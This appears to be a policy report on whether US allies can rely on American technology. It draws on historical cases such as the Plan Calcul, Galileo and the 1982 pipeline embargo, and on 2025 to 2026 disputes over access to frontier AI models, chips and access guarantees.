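The French government launched the Plan Calcul, its first national computer programme, in 1966, partly in response to the American refusal, which is the reason popular accounts give. Another reason was the trouble at Machines Bull, the leading French manufacturer. General Electric had taken control of Bull's computer business in 1964, and ministers were discussing the company's troubles more than a year before Washington refused the licence.

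Mounier-Kuhn describes the plan's goal as a middle range of business computers, with only a very vague project for a large machine, the P4. The new national company, CII, began partly with designs licensed from an American firm. A weapons designer who had lost access to the Control Data 6600 could not have replaced it with a CII machine.

CII attracted few private customers. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, finds that the state had hoped to create a normal industry but ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and client. France also kept buying computers from abroad. By 1969 it had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country in Europe, and Control Data alone had supplied 32 machines. CII joined a European venture with Siemens and Philips in 1973, but in 1975 the French government pulled out and chose to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, which was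 partly American-owned.

The closest precedent for today's argument about compute is a case of expensive hedging that did not produce the withheld technology, though the research institute founded under the Plan Calcul survives as Inria, one of Europe's main centres for computer science. The CEA's weapons division later took a narrower route that worked better. CEA explains that it began designing its supercomputers jointly with a French manufacturer because it needed permanent access to them "sans entraves" (without hindrance). Its computing power grew 500,000-fold in about twenty years. The processors were still American, but the project had a guaranteed customer with an exact requirement, which the Plan Calcul had mostly lacked.

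### How Washington and Paris made up

In 1966, the year after the computer licence was refused, France left NATO's integrated military command but stayed in the alliance. The refusal was at most a minor reason, because de Gaulle had been complaining about American dominance of the command since 1958.

President Nixon changed course in February 1970. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, he approved help with missiles and nuclear safety after meeting President Pompidou, and in 1971 took a middle position on computer exports. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger thought a better French force would strengthen the West against Moscow. The French said the assistance had saved them "time and money".

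Restored access gave Washington a new kind of influence. In 1973 Kissinger wanted to "whet their appetites" by giving the French small amounts of information, and he hoped that rivalry between Britain and France over nuclear aid would stop Europe from uniting against the United States. When Washington and Paris quarrelled over the Middle East that autumn, an American officer warned the French defence minister that French policy was removing the political basis for the two countries' understandings.

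Washington still barred the largest computers from weapons work. France ordered a newer Control Data machine, the 7600, after Kissinger promised sympathetic consideration and the Pentagon said there would be no problem. IBM then protested, because officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. In the 1975 *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt considered asking France, in return for the sale, to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere or to tighten its rules on nuclear exports. They doubted either would work, because there was "probably not enough leverage in the sale of one computer".

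French officials were still asking about the 7600 that November, as the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975) shows. In May 1976, eleven years into the ban, Kissinger recommended an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He wrote that a refusal would rebuff France on something it cared about and would slow its weapons programme without stopping it. Ford marked no decision on the memorandum.

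A dispute between the United States and France over jet engines ended better. General Electric wanted to develop an airliner engine with the French company SNECMA, using technology from the B-1 bomber, and the Nixon administration at first refused. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* records that Nixon approved the licence in June 1973, on condition that France protect the technology and not seek new tariffs on American aircraft. The engine, the CFM56, became one of the best-selling jet engines ever. Each company made half of it, so neither could easily build it without the other.

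### Galileo and the Siberian pipeline

Europe built Galileo even though the US had never cut off its access to GPS. The US military controlled GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. In December 2001, US Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote to European defence ministers to object to Galileo, partly because its planned signals could overlap with the ones American forces used. The overlap would have made it hard to jam Galileo in a war without also jamming GPS. European governments approved the project in March 2002.

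The two sides settled the matter in June 2004. The Europeans moved their signal away from the American military one, and both agreed on a common civilian signal. Ordinary phones now use both systems at once, which makes their positioning more accurate. But independence was slow and expensive. Galileo's first services started in December 2016, about eight years late, and its cost had risen from a little over €3 billion to around €10 billion after private investors backed out.

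In 1982 the allies could defy an American embargo without building anything. President Reagan wanted to punish the Soviet Union for martial law in Poland by stopping a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June he extended the embargo to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that made turbines under American licences. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy rejected the extension. The French government ordered companies to deliver, and Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest friend among the allied leaders, used a British law to forbid companies to comply. A Dutch court ordered the local subsidiary of a Texan company to honour its contract despite the embargo. The United States penalised several firms, then lifted the sanctions in November in return for talks on a common trade policy towards the Soviet bloc.

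The Dutch ruling resembles the case, raised earlier, of a German court ordering an American cloud subsidiary to keep serving a hospital. The 1982 ruling worked because the equipment, the factories and many of the necessary parts were already in Europe, so a court in The Hague could order the goods shipped. Such an order could not have restored the models that, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, allied users lost without warning in June 2026.

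### Three disputes of 2025

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule. Eighteen allies and partners could buy advanced chips almost freely. For nearly all other countries not under an arms embargo, officials would generally approve export license applications until the country had used up its allocation and then refuse them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The standard allocation equaled about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years. SpaceX's Colossus 2 site alone now has nearly 30 times that amount.

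The top tier included Germany, France, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It left out 17 of the 27 EU members and 19 of America's 31 NATO allies, including Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal and Greece. It also left out Israel and Singapore.

The caps had exceptions. Buyers could order up to about 1,700 H200 chips a year under a separate exception for small orders, and approved data centre operators could exceed the national limit. The rule's treatment of company nationality was more awkward for Europe. Under the text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), a buyer qualified for the top tier only if both its headquarters and the chips' destination were in listed countries. A Polish company therefore could not escape the cap by building in Germany. A German company using the top tier's exception had to promise not to rent its chips to a Polish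 company for training the largest closed models without American permission. The rule would have divided the EU's single market by treating companies differently depending on which member state they were based in.

The European Commission objected the same day, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, an argument it repeated in June 2026. Governments subject to the caps also complained, as did Nvidia. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them. No ally reached its cap. The episode suggests that the US government was willing to rank its allies, and that a supplier's lobbying and a change of president can undo such a ranking faster than any ally can build a chip industry.

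In March 2025, after a public row between President Trump and President Zelensky, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and then intelligence sharing. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that Ukrainian users had lost access to a US government imagery service. American officials linked the pause to Ukraine's attitude to peace talks. Ukraine had almost no alternative to American support, and on 11 March it accepted a proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The United States then ended the pause, about a week after it began. Ukraine is a partner and not a treaty ally, but this is one of the clearest modern cases of coercion.

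Ukraine also looked for other sources of intelligence afterwards. In January 2026 President Macron said that France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Outsiders cannot check the figure, and he has reasons to give a high one.

The International Criminal Court's trouble with Microsoft is the most disputed of the three cases. Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025 over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped serving the court. Both statements can be true, since an official can lose an account while the institution keeps its contract, but it remains unclear who closed Khan's account. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's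 office software with a German open-source package. Like Austria's armed forces, the court moved what was easiest to move, even though its own service had continued.

### Allies that stayed, and programmes that failed

An ally sometimes depends too heavily on its partner to pursue an alternative. In the mid-1970s South Korea, alarmed by American troop withdrawals, tried to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb. The United States threatened the wider relationship, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. South Korea wanted an alternative because it relied on American forces for its survival, but that reliance also made pursuing one too dangerous.

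Partners other than the United States have also withheld technology. As Britain was leaving the EU, the EU excluded it from security work on the encrypted signal of the Galileo navigation satellites, which Britain had helped pay for. In 2018 the British government announced a £92 million study of building its own satellite navigation system. It dropped the idea two years later and continued to use GPS.

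Other programmes failed even though no partner had cut them off. In 2012 the French state, fearing American law, backed two "sovereign" cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy, with up to €75 million each. Too few French businesses rented from them, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020.

### When allies left, hedged or made up

| Case | What the ally did | Time to a substitute | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
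| Britain, 1946 | Built a bomb | About 6 years | Access restored in 1958, followed by new dependence |
| France, 1965 | Used older American computers and subsidised a national firm | No equivalent from the national firm | Partial deal in 1966, secret help from 1970 |
| Europe and GPS | Built Galileo | About 15 years | Compatibility agreement in 2004 |
| Europe, 1982 | Ordered firms to defy the embargo | None needed | Washington gave way after 5 months |
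| Capped allies, 2025 | Protested | None | Washington withdrew the rule after 4 months |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Accepted a ceasefire proposal, then sought other sources | Partial | Access restored in about a week |
| Criminal Court, 2025 | Changed software | Days for email, longer for the rest | Left the supplier |

The allies that built a full replacement already had much of the knowledge they needed, and their governments funded the work for many years, whether or not anyone else bought the result. They were also building something that would stay useful longer than a stock of AI chips does, so Britain is a less encouraging precedent for replacing AI chips than it seems.

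Short disputes never directly led allies to stop relying on a partner's technology, because they ended before anyone could build an alternative. The June order, which lasted 18 days, was one of these short disputes, as were the pipeline dispute, the diffusion rule and the Ukrainian pause. Such episodes can lead governments to hedge afterwards if they keep funding alternatives once the alarm has passed, but France's Plan Calcul lasted less than a decade.

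Washington restored access for different reasons. Britain and France had made the refusal pointless by succeeding without American help. In 1982 and 2025, Washington's policy was also hurting companies that wanted to sell. Ukraine got its intelligence back by making concessions. An ally with neither a working substitute nor influential suppliers on its side would probably have to do the same, though most allies would have more countries supporting them than Ukraine did.

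Washington's motives also varied. It withheld bomb secrets from every country, and its main targets in 1982 and 2025 were the Soviet Union and China. Kennedy's conditions for France and the pause for Ukraine were attempts to change a partner's policy. Those are two clear examples in eighty years, which is few, though the Ukraine case is recent.

### What the famous cases leave out

Historians write about Britain's bomb and Galileo because allies built their own alternatives. Allies that accepted a refusal and bought a slower computer left few records, and those that gave in to an American threat before it was carried out may have left none. The well-known cases therefore make building an alternative look more common than it was, and may make American pressure look less effective.

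Allies can also repair a rift without the public record showing it. American help for the French nuclear force stayed secret until 1989, when the political scientist Richard Ullman described it in a magazine article. Anyone studying the case in 1985 would have taken France as proof that a determined ally can build a nuclear force without help, and would have concluded that the quarrel was never repaired.

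National pride also affects the record. A government that has spent heavily on independence is unlikely to publicize how much it still imports. Li reports that recent scholars have accused an influential group of French nuclear historians of defending the official line, and that others doubt whether France had an effective nuclear force under de Gaulle.

The biggest gap in this evidence is the trade that the United States allowed. Rusk wrote that the 1964 policy also required Washington to take "equally great pains" not to deny France things that would not help its nuclear weapons programme, and France did receive most of the large computers it wanted. To measure how often the United States uses its power over allies, a researcher would have to count the licences it granted as well as the few it refused.

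## Whether access guarantees can hold democratic cooperation together

In the 1960s France had a stronger claim to American uranium than to American computers because a written agreement covered the uranium. Allies now want a similar commitment for AI, but Roberto Viola failed to get one in Washington in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest such a commitment might contain published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access ends.

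A supplier can also have a good reason to cut access. If a model could help anyone disable a power grid, allies would want Washington to cut access at once. A useful guarantee therefore has to deter Washington from cutting access to win concessions, without hindering its response to a real danger.

| Guarantee | Who could break it, and how fast | What that would cost them | Could Washington still act on a real danger? |
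|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | The president, the same day | Some loss of reputation | Yes |
| Treaty | The president, usually after months of notice | Reputation, and whatever the ally gave in return | Only with an emergency clause |
| Statute | Congress, in months; a president who finds another legal power, sooner | A fight in Congress or the courts | Only with an emergency clause |
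| Notice period | Officials who declare an emergency, the same day | Little, unless someone checks the emergency | Yes, through that exception |
| Model weights on allied soil | The developer can stop updates at once but cannot recall the copy | Lost sales | Hardly |
| Allied-owned data centres | Washington, by refusing chips and updates, over months or years | Lost chip sales | Yes, for closed models |
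| Joint review | The White House, the same day | Allied expertise | Yes, if it may act first and explain afterwards |
| Limits built into chips | The designer, in seconds, if it kept a hidden way in; the owner, by tampering | Buyers' confidence in the chips | Depends on the design |

### Promises on paper

A political declaration is the easiest kind of guarantee to get, but also the easiest to abandon. Pax Silica's signatories promised only to try to provide access. A more specific agreement can still fail if it depends on another deal. The German Marshall Fund notes that a Supreme Court ruling on tariff powers complicated parts of the US-UK technology deal that were linked to earlier tariff talks.

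A treaty is a stronger commitment, but it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and presidents have left treaties without asking Congress. President Trump gave six months' notice before leaving a missile treaty with Russia in 2019. A ministry could move its records to another cloud in six months, but it could not build a data centre in that time.

A statute is harder for a president to escape, because only Congress can repeal it. Congress created a possible template in 2023, when it told the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain from most arms export licences once their own controls were comparable to American ones. The exemption took effect in September 2024. A similar law for AI could exempt allies that guard models and chips well. A president might still find another legal way to restrict access, since Howard Lutnick's June order applied existing export law to the use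 of a running model, which was new.

A notice period before access ends would work like an oil reserve. Most members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, which gives them time to find another seller. With 90 days' warning, a hospital could test another model and switch to it.

Three months' notice would not have helped in June, though, because officials considered the flaw in Fable 5 urgent and would have used any emergency exception. Without an exception, a model they thought dangerous would have stayed online for those three months. The exception therefore needs limits. For example, an emergency order could lapse after two weeks unless officials published their reasons, and it could apply equally to allied and American users.

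Equal treatment is the more promising limit because it would restrict Washington little in a real emergency. If a model is too dangerous for a hospital in Leeds, officials should want it out of a hospital in Ohio too. But to punish Germany under the same rule, they would have to cut off American companies as well. The rule would have changed nothing for the first 14 days of the June order, when nobody had access to either model. On 26 June, it could have let allied organisations as secure as the listed American ones regain access to Mythos 5.

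The rule would not suit every danger. If Washington had evidence that one foreign company was letting Chinese intelligence use a model, it would need to exclude that company alone. Allies could accept this if their own officials saw the evidence soon afterwards.

### Models and machines on allied soil

If Germany held a copy of a closed model and controlled the encryption keys and the machines running it, no order from Washington could switch it off. The developer could only stop sending updates. The copy would fall behind newer models within months, but a ministry would have that time to arrange a replacement.

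A ministry could afford to run the copy. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for its large open-weight model, Kimi K3. They put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, and at that rate 64 chips would cost about $2–3 million.

This is also the guarantee Washington has most reason to refuse. A thief who copied the weights could strip out the safeguards and keep the model for good. If researchers found a serious flaw after delivery, the developer could not withdraw the copy.

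Shared control would only partly reduce the risk that Washington cuts off an ally's access to an AI model. Around 1960, the United States and Britain used a dual-key system for American missiles based in England, so that neither could launch them alone. A similar system for an AI model would require both governments to consent to a shutdown. The second key guarded against a rash missile launch, but it would let an ally veto an emergency shutdown of the model. The two governments could let Washington suspend the model for a few days without the ally's consent, but this would bring back part of the risk of a cutoff.

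Allies might have more success asking for last year's model. By then open-weight models would often be nearly as good, so an attacker would gain less by stealing it. The older model would be a decent fallback for hospital records or office work, but a poor one for finding software flaws that attackers with newer models could also find.

Allied-owned data centres protect the machines, but Washington can still withdraw closed models. The proposed EU cloud law is meant to reduce dangers such as one described by the Centre for European Reform, in which an American president stops services because Europe has not followed his wishes. European ownership is a good answer to that threat for cloud services. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that a country relying on foreign models, clouds and industrial systems may keep formal sovereignty while losing practical control.

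### Joint review and limits in chips

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, where governments could settle disputes over export controls before those disputes did more damage. The group could build on a commitment in the US-EU trade framework to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, recommend regular policy talks, joint risk assessments and planning for possible retaliation by other countries.

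A working group could not stop a determined president, but it might prevent a mistake. In June, British testers could probably have checked Anthropic's finding that the flaw was not unique to Fable 5 within days. If they had confirmed it, Washington would have had less reason to keep the order in force for 18 days.

Joint testing proved fragile in the autumn. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until Americans had reviewed them. The stated reason was that "they're American companies". The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

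The institute had tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart only two months before the request, so even a close working relationship did not protect its access. The reversal suggests that someone in Washington saw a downside to losing the institute's help, but it gave the institute no right to the next model.

Limits built into chips could in theory bind both the supplier's government and the buyer. A chip could be designed to stop working outside the country it was sold to, which would hinder smuggling, but also to carry a licence that kept it working for five years regardless of US orders. So far American lawmakers have shown more interest in the first kind of limit. In 2025 members of Congress proposed mandatory location checks, which would help the US government but not the buyer.

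An ally might also suspect that the designer had left a hidden way to disable the chip, as Beijing suspected of Nvidia's chips in 2025. Hackers would look for the same way in, and the owner's engineers might try to remove the limits. Until outsiders can inspect both the chip and its software, allies can trust a guarantee built into the chip only as much as they trust the company that designed it.

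### What allies have tried

At the G7 summit in Evian in June, delegates and Lutnick discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the order against Anthropic. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). If Britain were a partner, every British hospital would be covered, whereas with a list of companies, Washington could choose which to exempt.

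In a joint statement on 17 June, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI. They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Nine days later, Lutnick released Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, but they were American. He then lifted the order altogether, which removed the immediate need for an exemption.

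Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 discussions. That overstates the change, because the June order had ended. But the EU still had no promise that would apply in the next emergency.

The scheme might have caused trouble even if it had worked. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that it would divide Western countries into those with broad access, those with limited access and those with none. Allies might tolerate this ranking if the criteria were public and any of them could meet it. But if officials decided case by case, each government would have a reason to seek a private deal instead of bargaining with the others.

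According to the German Marshall Fund, the EU also negotiated an agreement directly with Anthropic in early June to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5. Washington's order came within days, and ENISA did not start testing until September. The agreement gave no protection against the order, though it was useful once the order ended.

Access to US frontier AI was also an issue around NATO's July summit in Ankara. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, wrote that Washington's changes of course on access had frustrated European allies, but that the official programme would barely mention the subject. NATO decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked any text that limited its freedom of action.

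Some allies have looked for partners other than the United States. The EU and Canada signed a memorandum on AI in December 2025, hoping to gain bargaining power by working together. They could buy computing power together, keep spare capacity for each other and agree on a joint response to a cut-off. But neither can guarantee the other access to Nvidia chips or to a model as strong as Mythos 5.

France and India have a looser partnership. Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi co-chaired an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and their governments issued a joint declaration on AI. France has Mistral, and India has a huge market and developers who train models for Indian languages. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's programme as reliant on foreign capital and chips, and France also needs American chips. India has since signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations,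 so it seems to be adding partners without leaving the American system.

### Why Washington does not want to be bound

American officials justify keeping their freedom to act by saying the models are dangerous. Jacob Helberg said the June curbs were designed to keep infrastructure safe, according to Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*. The danger is real, since Stanciuc reports that Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test. Officials cannot know which future models will be unsafe, so they have reason not to promise access to them.

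Each new partner also adds a place from which access could leak to China. The White House worried about this with SK Telecom even before the June order. And if a guarantee were enforceable, an ally or customer might go to court during an emergency, when officials needed to act quickly.

These reasons justify an emergency clause, security conditions for partners and perhaps a rule that lawsuits cannot delay an urgent order, but they do not justify refusing every guarantee. Calcara and Meyers distinguish three purposes of American export controls: national security, industrial policy and commercial diplomacy. A guarantee with a good emergency clause would largely preserve Washington's ability to use controls for national security. It would mainly stop Washington from using access to favour American companies or win concessions in trade talks, and some officials may not want to give that up.

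Reiners thinks Washington should guarantee allies access to compute, partly because it has other ways to coerce them that would do less harm to itself. If he is right, Washington would give up little by promising not to cut them off. The promise could also keep allies in the shared system. In an earlier chapter's worked example, a guarantee that halved the damage from a cut-off was enough to keep a suspicious ally from leaving.

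According to Calcara and Meyers, Washington has pressed European governments to restrict exports of components for ASML's machines, which would affect Zeiss, Trumpf and the chemical company BASF. European allies could agree to some of those controls in exchange for assured access to American models.

### A hub with dependent partners

If nothing changes, Washington will keep deciding who gets American chips and models, and allies will negotiate one at a time. Washington could write common export controls on China quickly by itself, but its partners would have less reason to enforce them well, especially if they doubted that the rules would last. Calcara and Meyers report that European leaders fear any part of American policy could change in a deal between Washington and Beijing. After such a deal, American companies might take the sales to China that the Dutch government had given up.

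NATO systems would work together fairly easily because many would run the same American software. In 2025, NATO's operational command bought a version of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and planning system. But if all allies rely on the same supplier, one flaw or one order can affect them all at once.

Joint work on AI safety and cyber defence would continue when the White House allowed it. The German Marshall Fund says trust between American and European cyber specialists stayed strong after June because of years of joint operations. Such trust can survive a short cut-off, but British defenders still find fewer flaws without the best model.

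### A compact with shared rights

Under a compact, allies would accept duties such as tighter security and common controls on China, and receive rights in return. Kucik and Botting want members to be able to change suppliers, audit systems and challenge decisions without losing access to the wider network. The United States would still have the strongest companies, but it would have to follow a procedure before cutting off a member.

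Controls on China would probably take longer to agree on but be easier to enforce, because each government would have helped write them. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. It had no treaty, but it lasted more than four decades because its members largely agreed on the threat. The EU and the United States have also worked closely on export controls against Russia since 2022. They agree less about China, and EU governments also disagree with one another about it.

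A new group would have to move faster than today's export control bodies, which the German Marshall Fund argues have too many members, decide by consensus and update their lists too slowly for AI. A small coalition of countries that make essential parts of the AI supply chain could act sooner, though it would leave out some NATO allies. The San Francisco Declaration may be a start. Vinciguerra (2026) reports in *Pax Silica. Usa e alleati firmano l'intesa per una IA protetta* that its signatories agreed to draw up a joint list of AI technologies and supply chains that need more protection.

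NATO could set common technical standards so that a German command could replace an American model with a European one and still exchange plans with American forces. Building for two models would cost more than buying one, but a cut-off or a software flaw would be less likely to stop the whole alliance.

A compact would help most with safety work. Allied institutes could have the right to test models before release, and cyber defenders in member countries could keep priority access even when the public lost it. Developers seem open to part of this. According to the German Marshall Fund, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI used the G7 to call for a US-led coalition with binding safety rules and structured access to advanced models. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that President Trump discussed an American-led effort to coordinate standards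 the same day. If Washington alone wrote those standards, however, the coalition would be another arrangement centred on the United States.

### Separate blocs

Allies that lose hope of reliable access could build their own system, perhaps around the EU, Canada and some Asian partners. Few writers recommend a complete break. In *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, Blockmans (2026) calls for "selective technological sovereignty", in which the EU reduces its critical dependencies but keeps working with the United States on AI safety, chips and cybersecurity. Blocs could still form gradually if each government came to consider more of its systems critical.

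Common controls on China would weaken, though not disappear. Washington could still block ASML's sales because its machines contain American parts, but it would be forcing on Europeans a policy they didn't help write. European companies would then have a strong reason to design those parts out.

NATO might be affected sooner than trade. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move national security data to its own systems first and leave American technology in commercial use. This order makes sense as protection against a cut-off of American technology. But defence and intelligence systems also have the greatest need to work with American ones, so even a limited separation could slow joint operations unless both sides paid for reliable connections.

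In safety work, each bloc would test its own models and might hide flaws that embarrassed its companies. Attackers would not be confined to one bloc, because a technique that works on one model often works on others. Washington might also try to limit the Chinese models its allies can use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite July reports that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If allies came under pressure to follow, they could lose their main fallback while still building a replacement.

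### Signs to watch

| Outcome | What would show that it is under way | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Allies gain and lose access by American decision, without published criteria | Britain's institute lost and regained early access; Singapore needs licences despite joining the coalition |
| Compact | A binding text, equal treatment in emergencies and allied votes on common controls | A planned joint list of technologies to protect, but no access guarantee for the EU |
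| Separate blocs | Defence and intelligence bodies change suppliers, and allies adopt conflicting export rules | French and German domestic intelligence agencies have chosen alternatives to Palantir |

Most of this evidence points to a hub, with the intelligence agencies as the main exception. The German Marshall Fund reports that a French intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace Palantir with ChapsVision, a French company, six months after extending its Palantir partnership. A change this large takes more than a few days to plan, so the order against Anthropic is unlikely to have caused it.

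The joint list could help distinguish a hub from a compact. According to Vinciguerra, Helberg said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the EU would sign the San Francisco Declaration the following week. European members will have gained a real say in common controls if they can add or remove technologies, but if Washington writes the list and circulates it for signature, they will have taken on new duties without a new right of access.
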